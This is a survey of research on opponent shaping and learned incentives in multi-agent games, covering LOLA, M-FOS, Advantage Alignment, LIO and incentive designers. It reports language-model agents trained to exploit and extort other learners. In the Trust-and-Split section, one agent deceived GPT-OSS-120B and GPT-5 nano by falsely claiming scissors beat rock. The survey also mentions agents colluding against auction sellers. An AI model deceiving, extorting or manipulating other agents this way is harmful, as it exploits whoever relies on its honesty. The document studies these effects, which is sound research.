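Two agents that try to shape each other can also both end up with very low payoffs. LOLA treats its partner as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when the partner is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. In a version of Chicken where a collision gives each player −100, LOLA agents learned to drive straight to make the other swerve, and two of them playing each other averaged −85.96.

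### Model-free opponent shaping

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presented M-FOS, a method that learns from the partner's whole course of training, whereas LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS treats that training as a larger game in which each move is a choice of policy for the next complete episode. The partner then updates its own policy, and M-FOS chooses again. In the prisoner's dilemma this continued for 100 updates, and M-FOS learned to maximise its total reward over all of them. It had access to both players' current policies but did not need the partner's rewards or a formula for how the partner learned.

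Lu and colleagues then matched the methods against one another, using the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS | Ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

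Any player can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, but the ordinary learner and LOLA both scored lower than that against M-FOS. A fixed extortion strategy cannot push a partner's score below −2 once the partner has found its best reply. M-FOS exploited the time an ordinary learner needs to adjust. It played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy and defection, so the learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon.

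To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues replaced the ordinary learner with one that had access to M-FOS's next policy and could calculate a near-best reply. M-FOS could no longer exploit its opponent's slow adjustment. It converged on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy and averaged −0.71.

Two M-FOS agents cooperated, with policies close to tit-for-tat, but they needed a training schedule in which they first practised against ordinary learners and then played each other more and more often.

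### A language model that shapes another's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each moved by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The other tests of exploitation used Chicken and matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ.

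The ordinary learner saw the rules and the result of the previous round, and updated after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of all the results, such as how often both had cooperated. The count ran across five episodes, and the shaper updated only at the end of them, using its reward from all five. It could therefore learn how its play in one episode affected its partner's play after the partner had trained further.

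Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection and earned 1 each. A trained shaper averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4, while its partner averaged 0.10. In almost every round the partner cooperated and the shaper defected, although the partner could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly.

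The shaper also outscored its opponent in the other two games, averaging 2.98 to 1.01 in Chicken and 0.99 to −0.99 in matching pennies, where a player can always break even on average by choosing at random.

As a check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner a count of results within each episode. Both players still scored 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so more information during an episode was not enough. However, this count was reset after each episode while the shaper's was not, so the check does not separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from the effect of training it on rewards from several episodes.

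The same training could also produce cooperation when the shaper benefited from it. In Stag Hunt, two players earn most by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone for a safer reward. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4.

For a second test of cooperation, the researchers changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper earned 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3. Its partner kept the original payoffs, so it still had a reason to defect in any single round. Two ordinary learners defected even with this change, but the shaper produced almost complete cooperation, averaging 5.88 to its partner's 2.86. The researchers had also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, but that would have made cooperation its best move whatever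 the partner did, leaving the partner free to defect.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a training method that would make agents cooperate without leaving them open to exploitation. They first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning. They labelled the moves in the prisoner's dilemma A and B so that the models could not simply recognise the game. All the models initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but they drifted towards defection as training continued, losing whatever cooperative habits they had acquired earlier.

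LOLA was impractical here because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, a method that some of them had earlier helped to develop for small networks. An action's advantage is the difference between the return that follows it and the return the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training makes actions with positive advantages more probable. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at round t with

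A₁(t) + λ · δ · A₂(t) · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, δ is the discount, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The sum is a record of how well agent 1 has recently been doing. If it has been doing well, training favours actions that help agent 2. If it has been doing badly, training favours actions that hurt agent 2.

The settings used for the prisoner's dilemma are λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. Suppose defecting now has an advantage of 1 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the previous round was −2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × (−3) × (−1.8) = 2.43. The total is 3.43, so training makes defection more probable. If the previous advantage was +2, the total is −1.43 and training makes defection less probable. Agent 1 therefore learns to retaliate after bad rounds and cooperate after good ones.

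λ sets the strength of the added term. With λ at zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and every run in the prisoner's dilemma ended at the mutual-defection payoff of 1. With the term included, agents averaged 2.96 out of 3 in the same set of comparisons. If λ is too large, an agent can increase the term by making its own advantages negative. The method needs the other agent's rewards during training, but not once the agent is trained. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents that adds up the corresponding terms for all the others.

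### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues also designed Trust-and-Split, a game that depends on conversation. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values each at 1, but neither knows who has the winning hand until they have talked. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players divide the coins in proportion to their claims. Both hands and both claims become public before the next round, so a player can discover that the other has lied.

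The best joint plan is to tell the truth and give all the coins to the player who values them more. If each player has the winning hand half the time, each averages 50 per round under this plan. If both players always claim everything, they average 27.5. If only one does, that player averages 52.5 and its honest partner averages 25. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator raises a player's average by only 2.5 but lowers the partner's by 25.

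Because the game involves conversation, the researchers could not simply write fixed strategies to test against. Instead, they trained greedy agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and cooperative agents on the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows the average rewards per round.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
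| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

An agent trained with Advantage Alignment did only slightly worse against a greedy agent than another greedy agent would have. The greedy agent earned 30.0, much less than the 41.6 that two Advantage Alignment agents earned together, so greed left it worse off. Against cooperators, however, Advantage Alignment agents took somewhat more than half of the total, so they were not entirely fair.

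Results varied considerably between training runs. Two of the eight runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which partly explains why the self-play average was well below 50. All the successful agents were based on one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed output.

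### What "robust" means in each test

Foerster and colleagues described LOLA as robust against attacks that use higher-order gradients. They tested it against a second-order LOLA agent, which anticipates the next step of a LOLA learner instead of an ordinary learner. This agent averaged −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against itself. They warned that a broader search might still find a way to exploit LOLA, and M-FOS exploited it five years later.

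Lu and colleagues found that attack with only one of the two search methods they tried, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. They trained M-FOS with a policy-gradient method and with a genetic algorithm, which tries many random variations and keeps the best. The policy-gradient version failed to exploit LOLA, averaging −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. The genetic algorithm found the policy that averaged −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

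Garcia Segura and colleagues use "robustness" to mean how reliably the attacker, here a shaper, succeeds. They trained new shapers against learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, and the shapers averaged at least 3.95 against all of them in the prisoner's dilemma. Every opponent was an ordinary learner, and none had trained to resist or defeat a finished shaper. The results are strong evidence that ordinary learners are vulnerable, but the experiments did not test how a shaper would fare against a more sophisticated opponent.

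The greedy agents in the table had learned without meeting Advantage Alignment, so Piche and colleagues ran a harder test in which they froze the trained Advantage Alignment agents and trained new ones to earn as much as possible against them. The new agents learned to cooperate and gained no advantage. The same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, produced an agent that could exploit it after about 50 training steps. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted the claim and gave up coins. GPT-5 nano was vulnerable to a similar attack in the only run the researchers carried out.

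This is good evidence that the frozen agents can resist a selfish opponent trained this way, though the attack used only one kind of search. But a hostile opponent willing to accept a reward of about 30 could hold an Advantage Alignment agent to about 26 by playing greedily, and it would have no reason to stop.

Freezing an agent's parameters also does not necessarily protect it from being shaped, because it can still adapt during a game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent against many randomly chosen strategies until it could work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adjust to it. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adapted.

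The same vulnerability can lead to cooperation when both agents have it. Weis and colleagues trained two extortionate agents against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning could produce cooperation if agents played half their games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as did agents that were told whom they were facing. Neither group needed to work out its opponent's strategy during the game, so neither developed the adaptability that made shaping possible.

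In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) make attacks part of training. Their method, DUOS, learns a rule for updating an agent's policy from the agent's own experience. They note that a high return does not show that the rule is robust to opponents trained to exploit it, so they freeze the rule, train an exploiter against it, add that exploiter to the pool of opponents and resume training. They repeat this process six times. Each exploiter can see the agent's current policy and chooses its own after the agent has updated.

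## The Escape Room game and agents that learn to pay each other

The agents described so far influence one another only through their moves. In 2020, Yang and colleagues let learning agents also reward each other for help, much as people pay for it. They tested this in the prisoner's dilemma and in the Escape Room, a game they designed in which a selfish agent has no reason to help unless another agent rewards it.

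### The rules

In ER(N,M), N agents start in the same position. In each step, every agent can stay where it is, move to a lever or move to a door. The door opens when at least M agents are at the lever. The agents can see one another's positions, and they all choose at the same time. The environment reward, which is what the game itself pays, works as follows:

- An agent that stays in place gets 0.
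- An agent that is at the door when it opens gets 10, whether it has just arrived or was already waiting there.
- An agent that makes any other move gets −1.

An episode ends when an agent leaves by the door, or after five steps.

Nobody can be at the lever and the door at once, so M agents have to take a penalty of 1 each before the others can collect 10 each. The best possible collective return, the sum of all the agents' environment rewards, is therefore 10(N − M) − M. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) gives the same formula. This is 9 in ER(2,1), 8 in ER(3,2) and 17 in ER(5,3).

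Some puzzle benchmarks have similar names but test the abilities of a single agent working alone. In *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), AI models search twenty virtual rooms for clues and keys. *Escape Room* (Menashe and Stone, 2018) generates puzzles for agents that have to break a long task into smaller ones.

### Why nobody pulls the lever

The table shows the environment rewards for the first step of ER(2,1), with the row player's first.

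| | Column stays | Column pulls the lever | Column goes to the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row stays** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| **Row pulls the lever** | −1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, 10 |
| **Row goes to the door** | −1, 0 | 10, −1 | −1, −1 |

Pulling the lever gives −1 whatever the other agent does, while staying gives 0, so staying strictly dominates pulling. If nobody pulls, the door stays shut and walking to it also gives −1. The only equilibrium of this table is therefore for both agents to stay and get 0.

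Having five steps doesn't help, because an agent that is at the lever when the door opens has lost at least 1 in reward getting there and collects nothing, so it would have done better never to move. Therefore, for any N and M, selfish agents can't be in equilibrium if they have settled in advance who will pull the lever.

Ordinary learners behave much as this predicts. Agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, never learned to pull the lever. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, some ordinary learners stayed at the start and others walked to the door, so their collective return was negative.

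### Compensation instead of reciprocity

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players gain if they both cooperate, but in ER(2,1) they each lose 1 if they both pull the lever. To succeed, they have to do different things, and the one who pulls the lever ends up worse off than if neither had moved. The game therefore tests whether agents can divide up a task and compensate whoever takes the loss.

The threat to stop cooperating sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it does not work within a single episode of the Escape Room, where an agent gets 0 for refusing to pull the lever and −1 for helping. Over many episodes, two agents could take turns at the lever and average 4.5 each. The Escape Room therefore reverses the usual condition for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, 2R > T + S. If pulling the lever counts as cooperating, 2R is −2 and T + S is 9.

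Taking turns requires agents to keep track of whose turn it is, and Mohamed and colleagues found this hard to achieve. Their agents did not pay each other. Each agent learned a model of its own rewards, used it to judge how well the others were doing, and gave some weight to the others' outcomes when it trained. With two versions of the method, five agents reached the optimal collective return of 17, but the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Adding a running record of each agent's gains across episodes spread the penalty more evenly, but the collective return was only about a quarter of the optimum because the agents had no information about who should pull next.

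A payment can resolve the dilemma within one episode. If the agent at the door gives 3 to the agent at the lever, they end up with 7 and 2 respectively, and both are better off than if they had stayed put. Any payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off.

Payments don't guarantee fair compensation in every game of this kind. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give an example in which two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A, and −2 each if they choose differently. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. If the second player expects the first to choose B, a payment of 1 makes B as good as A for the second player. It then gets −2, rather than the 0 it would have had if both had chosen A. In the Escape Room, an agent can always get 0 by staying put, so a payer has to offer at least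 1 to an agent that judges its options correctly.

### How LIO works

Yang and colleagues call their method Learning to Incentivize Others, or LIO. Each LIO agent has a policy, which chooses its moves, and a separate incentive function, which decides how much to give each of the other agents for what they do. Both are small neural networks. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play an episode. In each step, once they have all chosen their moves, each agent's incentive function takes in the others' moves and gives each of them a reward.
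2. Each agent adds the incentives it received to its environment reward and takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on the total.
3. The agents play a second episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for the incentives it gave in the first.

The two parts of an agent therefore have different objectives. The policy maximises the expected value of

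Σₜ δᵗ · (environment reward + incentives received)

where δ is the discount factor, set at 0.99. The incentive function maximises the expected value of

Σₜ δᵗ · (environment reward in the second episode) − α · Σₜ δᵗ · (incentives given in the first episode)

The weight α sets how much of what the agent gives away counts as a loss to it: all of it at α = 1 and none of it at α = 0.

The second episode is needed because an incentive takes effect too late for an ordinary learner to count its benefit. An LIO agent waits for the recipient's learning step, then calculates how its incentives contributed to the result by multiplying two effects: how a change in its incentives would have changed the recipient's new policy, and how a change in that policy would change the LIO agent's own environment reward.

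Suppose agent 1 in ER(2,1) always goes to the door, while agent 2 pulls the lever with probability q and otherwise stays put. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of c for each pull, agent 2's expected reward is q(c − 1), so a learning step of size β changes q by β(c − 1). Agent 1 gets 10 when agent 2 pulls and −1 when it doesn't, an average of 11q − 1. Raising c by 1 makes q higher by β after the learning step, which raises agent 1's next expected reward by 11β. If giving doesn't reduce agent 1's own reward, agent 1 always gains by raising c, and once c is above 1, agent 2 learns to pull more often.

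LOLA predicts its partner's next learning step and can influence that step only through its own moves, whereas LIO measures the effect of a learning step its partner has already taken.

Yang and colleagues limited each incentive to between 0 and a maximum, which was 2 in the Escape Room and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. They chose maximums high enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. They also made the agents choose some moves at random, because agents can't learn the value of pulling the lever unless one of them pulls it. The share of random moves in the Escape Room fell during training to 10 per cent with two agents and 30 per cent with three.

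### Why two LIO agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma

Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents reach mutual cooperation in a simplified prisoner's dilemma, where each agent's policy is a single probability of cooperating. The game uses the payoffs from the LOLA experiments (0, −1, −2 and −3), so cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

Suppose an agent gives its partner c for cooperating and d for defecting. The slope of the partner's expected reward with respect to its probability of cooperating is therefore

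c − d − 1

The partner learns to cooperate more only if the incentive for cooperating exceeds the incentive for defecting by more than 1.

The partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to the agent, so every update of the incentive function raises c and lowers d. In a single-round version, each changes by 2βκ, where β is the partner's learning step size and κ is the incentive function's step size. Eventually c − d exceeds 1, and from then on the partner cooperates more with every update. The partner's incentive function has the same effect on the agent, so both end up cooperating.

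For example, suppose β is 0.1, κ is 1, and the partner initially cooperates half the time. Both incentives start at zero, and d stays there because the tested version of LIO doesn't allow negative incentives. Each update raises c by 0.2. The partner's probability of cooperating first drops to 0.2, because c is still too small to cover the cost. It begins to recover when c passes 1, and reaches 1 at the fifteenth learning step. By that point, the agent is paying 2.8 for cooperation worth only 2 to it.

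The agent overpays because the proof leaves out the charge for giving, so nothing limits the size of its payments. The proof also assumes that the agents can calculate every slope exactly, and it allows d to fall below zero, which amounts to a fine for defecting. But its main step applies to any prisoner's dilemma, not just one with these payoffs. A player always gets more when its partner cooperates, so a player that can give incentives for free always gains by encouraging cooperation.

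### Results in the small games

Yang and colleagues ran each prisoner's dilemma and Escape Room experiment 20 times. In the prisoner's dilemma, where agents saw the result of the previous round, two LIO agents had a combined reward close to the best possible −2 per round. LIO agents also came close to the optimum in the Escape Room, with combined returns near 9 in ER(2,1) and near 8 in ER(3,2).

The researchers also gave ordinary policy-gradient agents a "give-reward" action, which transferred either a fixed amount or an amount the agent chose, depending on the version. These agents sometimes got others to pull the lever, but the results varied widely between runs. LOLA agents with the same action were also unreliable. This supports the explanation that ordinary learners don't count rewards far enough ahead to include the benefit of a gift. The test is confounded, however, because agents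 using the give-reward action lost as much reward as they transferred, while LIO's policy lost none for its gifts.

At the end of training, Yang and colleagues classed each Escape Room agent as a "Cooperator" if it was more likely to go to the lever, or a "Winner" if it was more likely to go to the door. Cooperators received incentives for pulling the lever and almost nothing for other moves. The researchers report that Winners also ended up receiving almost nothing, because Cooperators had nothing to gain by rewarding them. A NeurIPS reviewer questioned this account because, in the plot for ER(3,2), Winners seemed to receive about as much as Cooperators for pulling the lever. One possible reason is that a pull by any agent helps whoever is at the door, so the others may reward it even when a Winner does it.

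The reviewed version of the paper tested groups of at most three agents, and another reviewer asked for larger ones. The published version adds ER(5,3), where LIO also reached the optimum.

The result was less equal when only one player in the prisoner's dilemma used LIO. The LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding its partner, an ordinary policy-gradient learner, for cooperating. Their combined environment reward was close to −3, with about 0 for the LIO agent and −3 for the learner. Without incentives, the learner could have expected about −2 from mutual defection. The LIO agent had no reason to cooperate because its partner didn't reward it for doing so.

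### The asymmetric version

Yang and colleagues also tested a two-player Escape Room with fixed roles. Agent A1 can move only between the start and the door, and agent A2 only between the start and the lever. A2 receives a penalty whenever it moves. A1 receives a penalty on each step when A2 is not pulling the lever, and a reward of 10 at the door if A2 is pulling it. A1 sees A2's move before choosing its own. The best combined return is again 9, but A2 can never get a positive reward from the game itself.

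This version isolates the problem of compensation because the agents don't have to decide who will pull. Two ordinary learners still failed. A2 learned to do nothing, so A1 received a penalty at every step. Adding a give-reward action to A1 did not help. A LOLA agent with this action found the cooperative solution in only 2 of 20 runs. When A1 used LIO and A2 was an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the combined return quickly rose to nearly 9.

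The researchers also tried letting A1 learn on a slower schedule than A2. A1 kept its policy fixed over many of A2's episodes, then updated it based on its results in a set of test episodes. This improved the combined return, but much more slowly than LIO did, and it required a fast-learning partner. When a version of LIO used a single episode both to train A2 and to judge the incentives, A1 earned less and gave away more than necessary.

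LIO did not fully compensate A2. Even with the incentives it received, A2's average reward was between −1 and 0, so it would have been better off never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that A1 had to offset A2's penalty for pulling the lever only early in training. Once A2 regularly pulled the lever, it explored less and less, so it might not go back to staying put even when the incentive no longer offset the penalty. An agent that could recalculate its best move at any time would have gone back. Incentives can therefore produce an almost perfect collective return while leaving the agent that takes the penalty worse off for taking part.

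### What the agents need to know and what they can refuse

In its basic form, LIO requires each agent to know the others' policies and how they learn. Yang and colleagues also tested a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their moves. This version solved both ER(2,1) and ER(3,2), though more slowly. But each agent still needed to know what the others observed and what rewards they received. One reviewer pointed out that many researchers would not call such a method decentralised. Mohamed and colleagues avoid the need to see others' rewards by having each agent apply its own reward model to the other agents. This works best when all agents value the same things.

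Recipients in LIO can't refuse an incentive. Incentives are never negative, so a learner that cares only about its immediate total reward has no reason to refuse one. But an incentive also changes what the recipient will do later, which makes the recipient vulnerable if the incentives stop. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how the giver behaves. They leave open how to prevent agents from using incentives to exploit others.

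### Would it still pay to give at full price?

Other researchers have studied gifts that come out of the giver's own reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes the principle as "what I give is what I lose". *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses the same rule, so gifts move reward between agents without changing the total. In LIO, a gift raises the reward that the recipient's policy learns from without lowering the reward that the giver's policy learns from. If the agent at the door gives 2 in ER(2,1), the two policies learn from rewards of 10 and 1, which total 11, although the game's own rewards total only 9.

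Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not bear the cost of a gift because it doesn't decide what to give. In a single round, this doesn't affect the giver's choice of move. The size of the gift depends on what the partner does, so a giver in the prisoner's dilemma would pay the same amount whether it cooperated or defected. In a longer game, the giver's moves can affect what its partner does later and therefore how much the giver has to pay, so a policy that ignores the cost may choose different moves from one that counts it.

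The cost matters more for the incentive function. In the prisoner's dilemma runs, Yang and colleagues set α to zero, so giving rewards cost the LIO agents nothing. The next table shows what the LIO agent and the ordinary learner would each get per round if the LIO agent defected and paid in full for its partner's cooperation.

| Payment for cooperating | LIO agent | Ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
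| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each agent −2, so both gain from any payment between 1 and 2. At 3, the maximum Yang and colleagues allowed, the LIO agent would lose out. Whether the LIO agent exploited its partner therefore depends on the size of the payment and on whether the incentive has any value outside training.

If both agents pay, the payments cancel out and each gets −1. When the payment is just above 1, neither agent gains by ending its payments, because it would save about 1 and lose cooperation worth 2. More generally, when two players are cooperating, each gives up T − R by not defecting, and its cooperation is worth R − S to its partner. The partner can pay enough to sustain that cooperation and still benefit if R − S is greater than T − R, which is equivalent to the usual condition 2R > T + S.

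Two studies in which the payer bears the full cost reach similar conclusions. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. A player who defects would lose 0.8 if its partner stopped cooperating, but has to pay only 0.2 to prevent this. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, by Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), players set a payment rule for their learning agents and then let the agents play. In their example, mutual defection gives each player 1/3. If the first player offers slightly more than 1/3 for cooperation, its own agent learns to defect and the other learns to cooperate. The first player then gets almost 5/3 and the second slightly more than 1/3. The roles are divided as they are between LIO and the ordinary learner, and both players benefit even though the first one pays in full.

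Paying the maximum incentive of 2 would also be worthwhile in the Escape Room. In ER(2,1), the agent at the door would keep 8 and the agent at the lever would gain 1. In ER(3,2), the agent at the door would have to pay two others and would keep 6.

LIO would have trouble learning to make these payments if they were counted in full against the giver's reward, however, because it counts only the benefit in the next episode. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, raising the payment for cooperation by 1 increases the giver's reward in the next episode by 2β, where β is the policy learning rate. The prisoner's dilemma runs used a β of 0.001, which makes the gain 0.002. If the partner already cooperates half the time, the giver immediately loses an extra 0.5 to the higher payment. The change in the partner's behaviour would have to last 250 episodes to make up for this. Yang and colleagues trained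 for 60,000 episodes, so the higher payment could well benefit the giver overall, but LIO would calculate a net loss and reduce the payment.

In this example, LIO would raise the payment only if α were below 0.004. Yang and colleagues found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. They warn that the method is sensitive to α, because a heavy charge drives incentives to zero before the agents have learned what incentives can achieve. A reviewer asked for a systematic study of α's effect, which the published paper does not include. Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the charge during training, or having the giver look ahead over several of the recipient's learning steps.

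The Escape Room runs set α to 1, nominally the full charge for giving, but the training method weakened the charge's effect. Yang and colleagues trained the charge with its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels out differences in the size of slopes, and gave it a learning rate one tenth of the incentive function's. The charge therefore pushed incentives down in much smaller steps than the benefit pushed them up, regardless of how large the charge was. These runs show that LIO agents can find a useful division of labour when the charge does little to discourage giving, but they are weak evidence that the agents would find it if the charge had its full effect.

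Full-price payments can create problems of their own. Geffner and colleagues use a version of Chicken to illustrate a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie. In the best outcome, the first player swerves and gets 1, while the second goes straight and gets 2. Before the game, the first player makes a binding promise to pay the second 20 if this outcome occurs. Swerving now risks having to pay the 20, so the first player will certainly go straight and the second has to swerve. The first player gets 2 without paying anything, and the second gets 0. LIO agents couldn't use this trick, since they make no binding promises and their policies don't account for what they give. Geffner and colleagues propose that players commit to payments in small instalments, with every player free to end the process after each one. They prove that this can restore the efficient outcome in almost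 all finite games.

Agents that pay each other can also harm people outside the arrangement. Kolumbus and colleagues found that in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders' agents could pay each other to collude and leave the seller with almost no revenue.

In larger groups, each agent may do better if another agent pays. In ER(5,3), two agents leave by the door and three pull the lever, so the pullers need at least 3 in total. Either agent at the door could pay all of this and still keep 7, but it would keep 10 if the other paid. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) calls this kind of problem a second-order social dilemma. Agents that learn early to reward others tend to be exploited by those that don't, so they stop giving and the group returns to the original dilemma. LIO agents avoided this in ER(5,3), but giving was penalized so lightly that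 they had little to gain by letting another agent pay.

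## A central designer of incentives in the Escape Room

LIO works only if the agents have a reason to reward one another. A central designer removes this requirement by setting rewards for all the agents from outside the game, with the aim of maximizing their collective return. Similarly, a city that charges drivers to use busy roads can't steer the cars but can change what each route costs.

Economists call this kind of problem a reverse Stackelberg game. The designer announces a rule, such as a reward of 1.1 for each pull of the lever, and the agents respond to it. The best rule is hard to find because it depends on what the agents will eventually learn to do under it, which may take them many episodes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, note that the seemingly simpler approach of sharing all rewards equally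 is known to be suboptimal, even though every agent would then want the best collective return. Redistributing income uniformly, for example, lowers productivity.

### The best possible return

In ER(5,2), two of the five agents have to pull the lever, losing 1 each, and the other three can then collect 10 each. The best collective return is therefore 28. A third agent at the lever would lose 1 instead of gaining 10, reducing the total to 17. With only one agent at the lever, the door would stay shut.

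Each agent that pulls needs an incentive of just over 1. Some researchers subtract these incentives from the collective return and others don't, so they report different numbers for the same behaviour.

| | ER(5,2) | ER(10,5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the agents that leave | 3 × 10 = 30 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Penalties for the agents that pull | −2 | −5 |
| **Best collective return** | **28** | **45** |
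| Smallest incentives that work | just over 2 | just over 5 |
| Best return minus incentives | just under 26 | just under 40 |

The designer doesn't have to choose which agents pull. Suppose it pays 1.1 for pulling and nothing for other moves. In ER(5,2), an agent that expects one other agent to pull gets 0.1 for pulling, 0 for staying and −1 for walking to a closed door, so it pulls. If it expects two others to pull, it gets 10 at the door and 0.1 at the lever, so it leaves. When each agent sticks to a single move, the only equilibria have exactly two agents pulling and three leaving.

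### Learning through the agents' updates

Yang and colleagues call their method MetaGrad. It learns from the agents' next update and a second episode, as LIO does, but a single neural network sets the incentives for everyone. The network takes in the agents' positions and moves, and sets an incentive between 0 and 2 for each of the three possible moves. Every agent that makes the same move gets the same amount. Training adjusts the network to raise the collective return minus a penalty for the incentives.

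The designer needs access to the agents' policy parameters and gradients for this calculation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead use models of the agents estimated from their moves.

In eight runs of each game, MetaGrad's reward, after subtracting incentives, converged to about 26 in ER(5,2) and 40 in ER(10,5). In ER(2,1), the designer gave the agent that learned to pull slightly more than 1 for pulling during most of training, which offset its loss. The agent that learned to leave eventually received nothing. LIO failed to offset the puller's loss in the version of the game with fixed roles.

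The main baseline was a designer that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and treated its incentives as actions. It failed in seven of eight runs, and the successful run used the same random seed as the hyperparameter search. Like the agents with a give-reward action in the LIO experiments, it judged its incentives by the current episode, before they had changed anyone's behaviour. It also got no useful signal from incentives below 1, because they were too small to get the door open.

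Yang and colleagues also tested an earlier planner that predicts the agents' next learning step, much as LOLA does. This planner learned more slowly than MetaGrad in ER(2,1) and became unstable, so they stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

### Learning from recorded play

*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) presented a designer that needs no access to the agents' parameters and makes no assumptions about how they learn. It records the agents' observations, actions and rewards, and uses them to estimate the total future reward that would follow each possible move, for the agent and for the group.

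For example, suppose that in ER(5,2) one agent is going to the lever and three are going to the door. The table shows the results of the fifth agent's choice, counting only the current step.

| Fifth agent's move | Its own reward | Group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | −1 | 28 |
| Stay | 0 | −4 |
| Go to the door | −1 | −5 |

Staying is best for the agent, but pulling is best for the group. IQ-Flow treats this mismatch as an error in a classification task where "pull" is the correct answer. It adjusts the incentives until pulling also has the highest estimated reward for the agent. If the agent's best action already matches the group's, it makes no such adjustment. Two optional penalties discourage unnecessary or excessive incentives.

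Guresti and colleagues found that IQ-Flow also removes the dilemma from the prisoner's dilemma, both in the payoffs of a single round and in the estimated long-term rewards. IQ-Flow changes the game so that any agent pursuing its own reward should cooperate, whereas MetaGrad calculates how to push particular learners towards cooperation.

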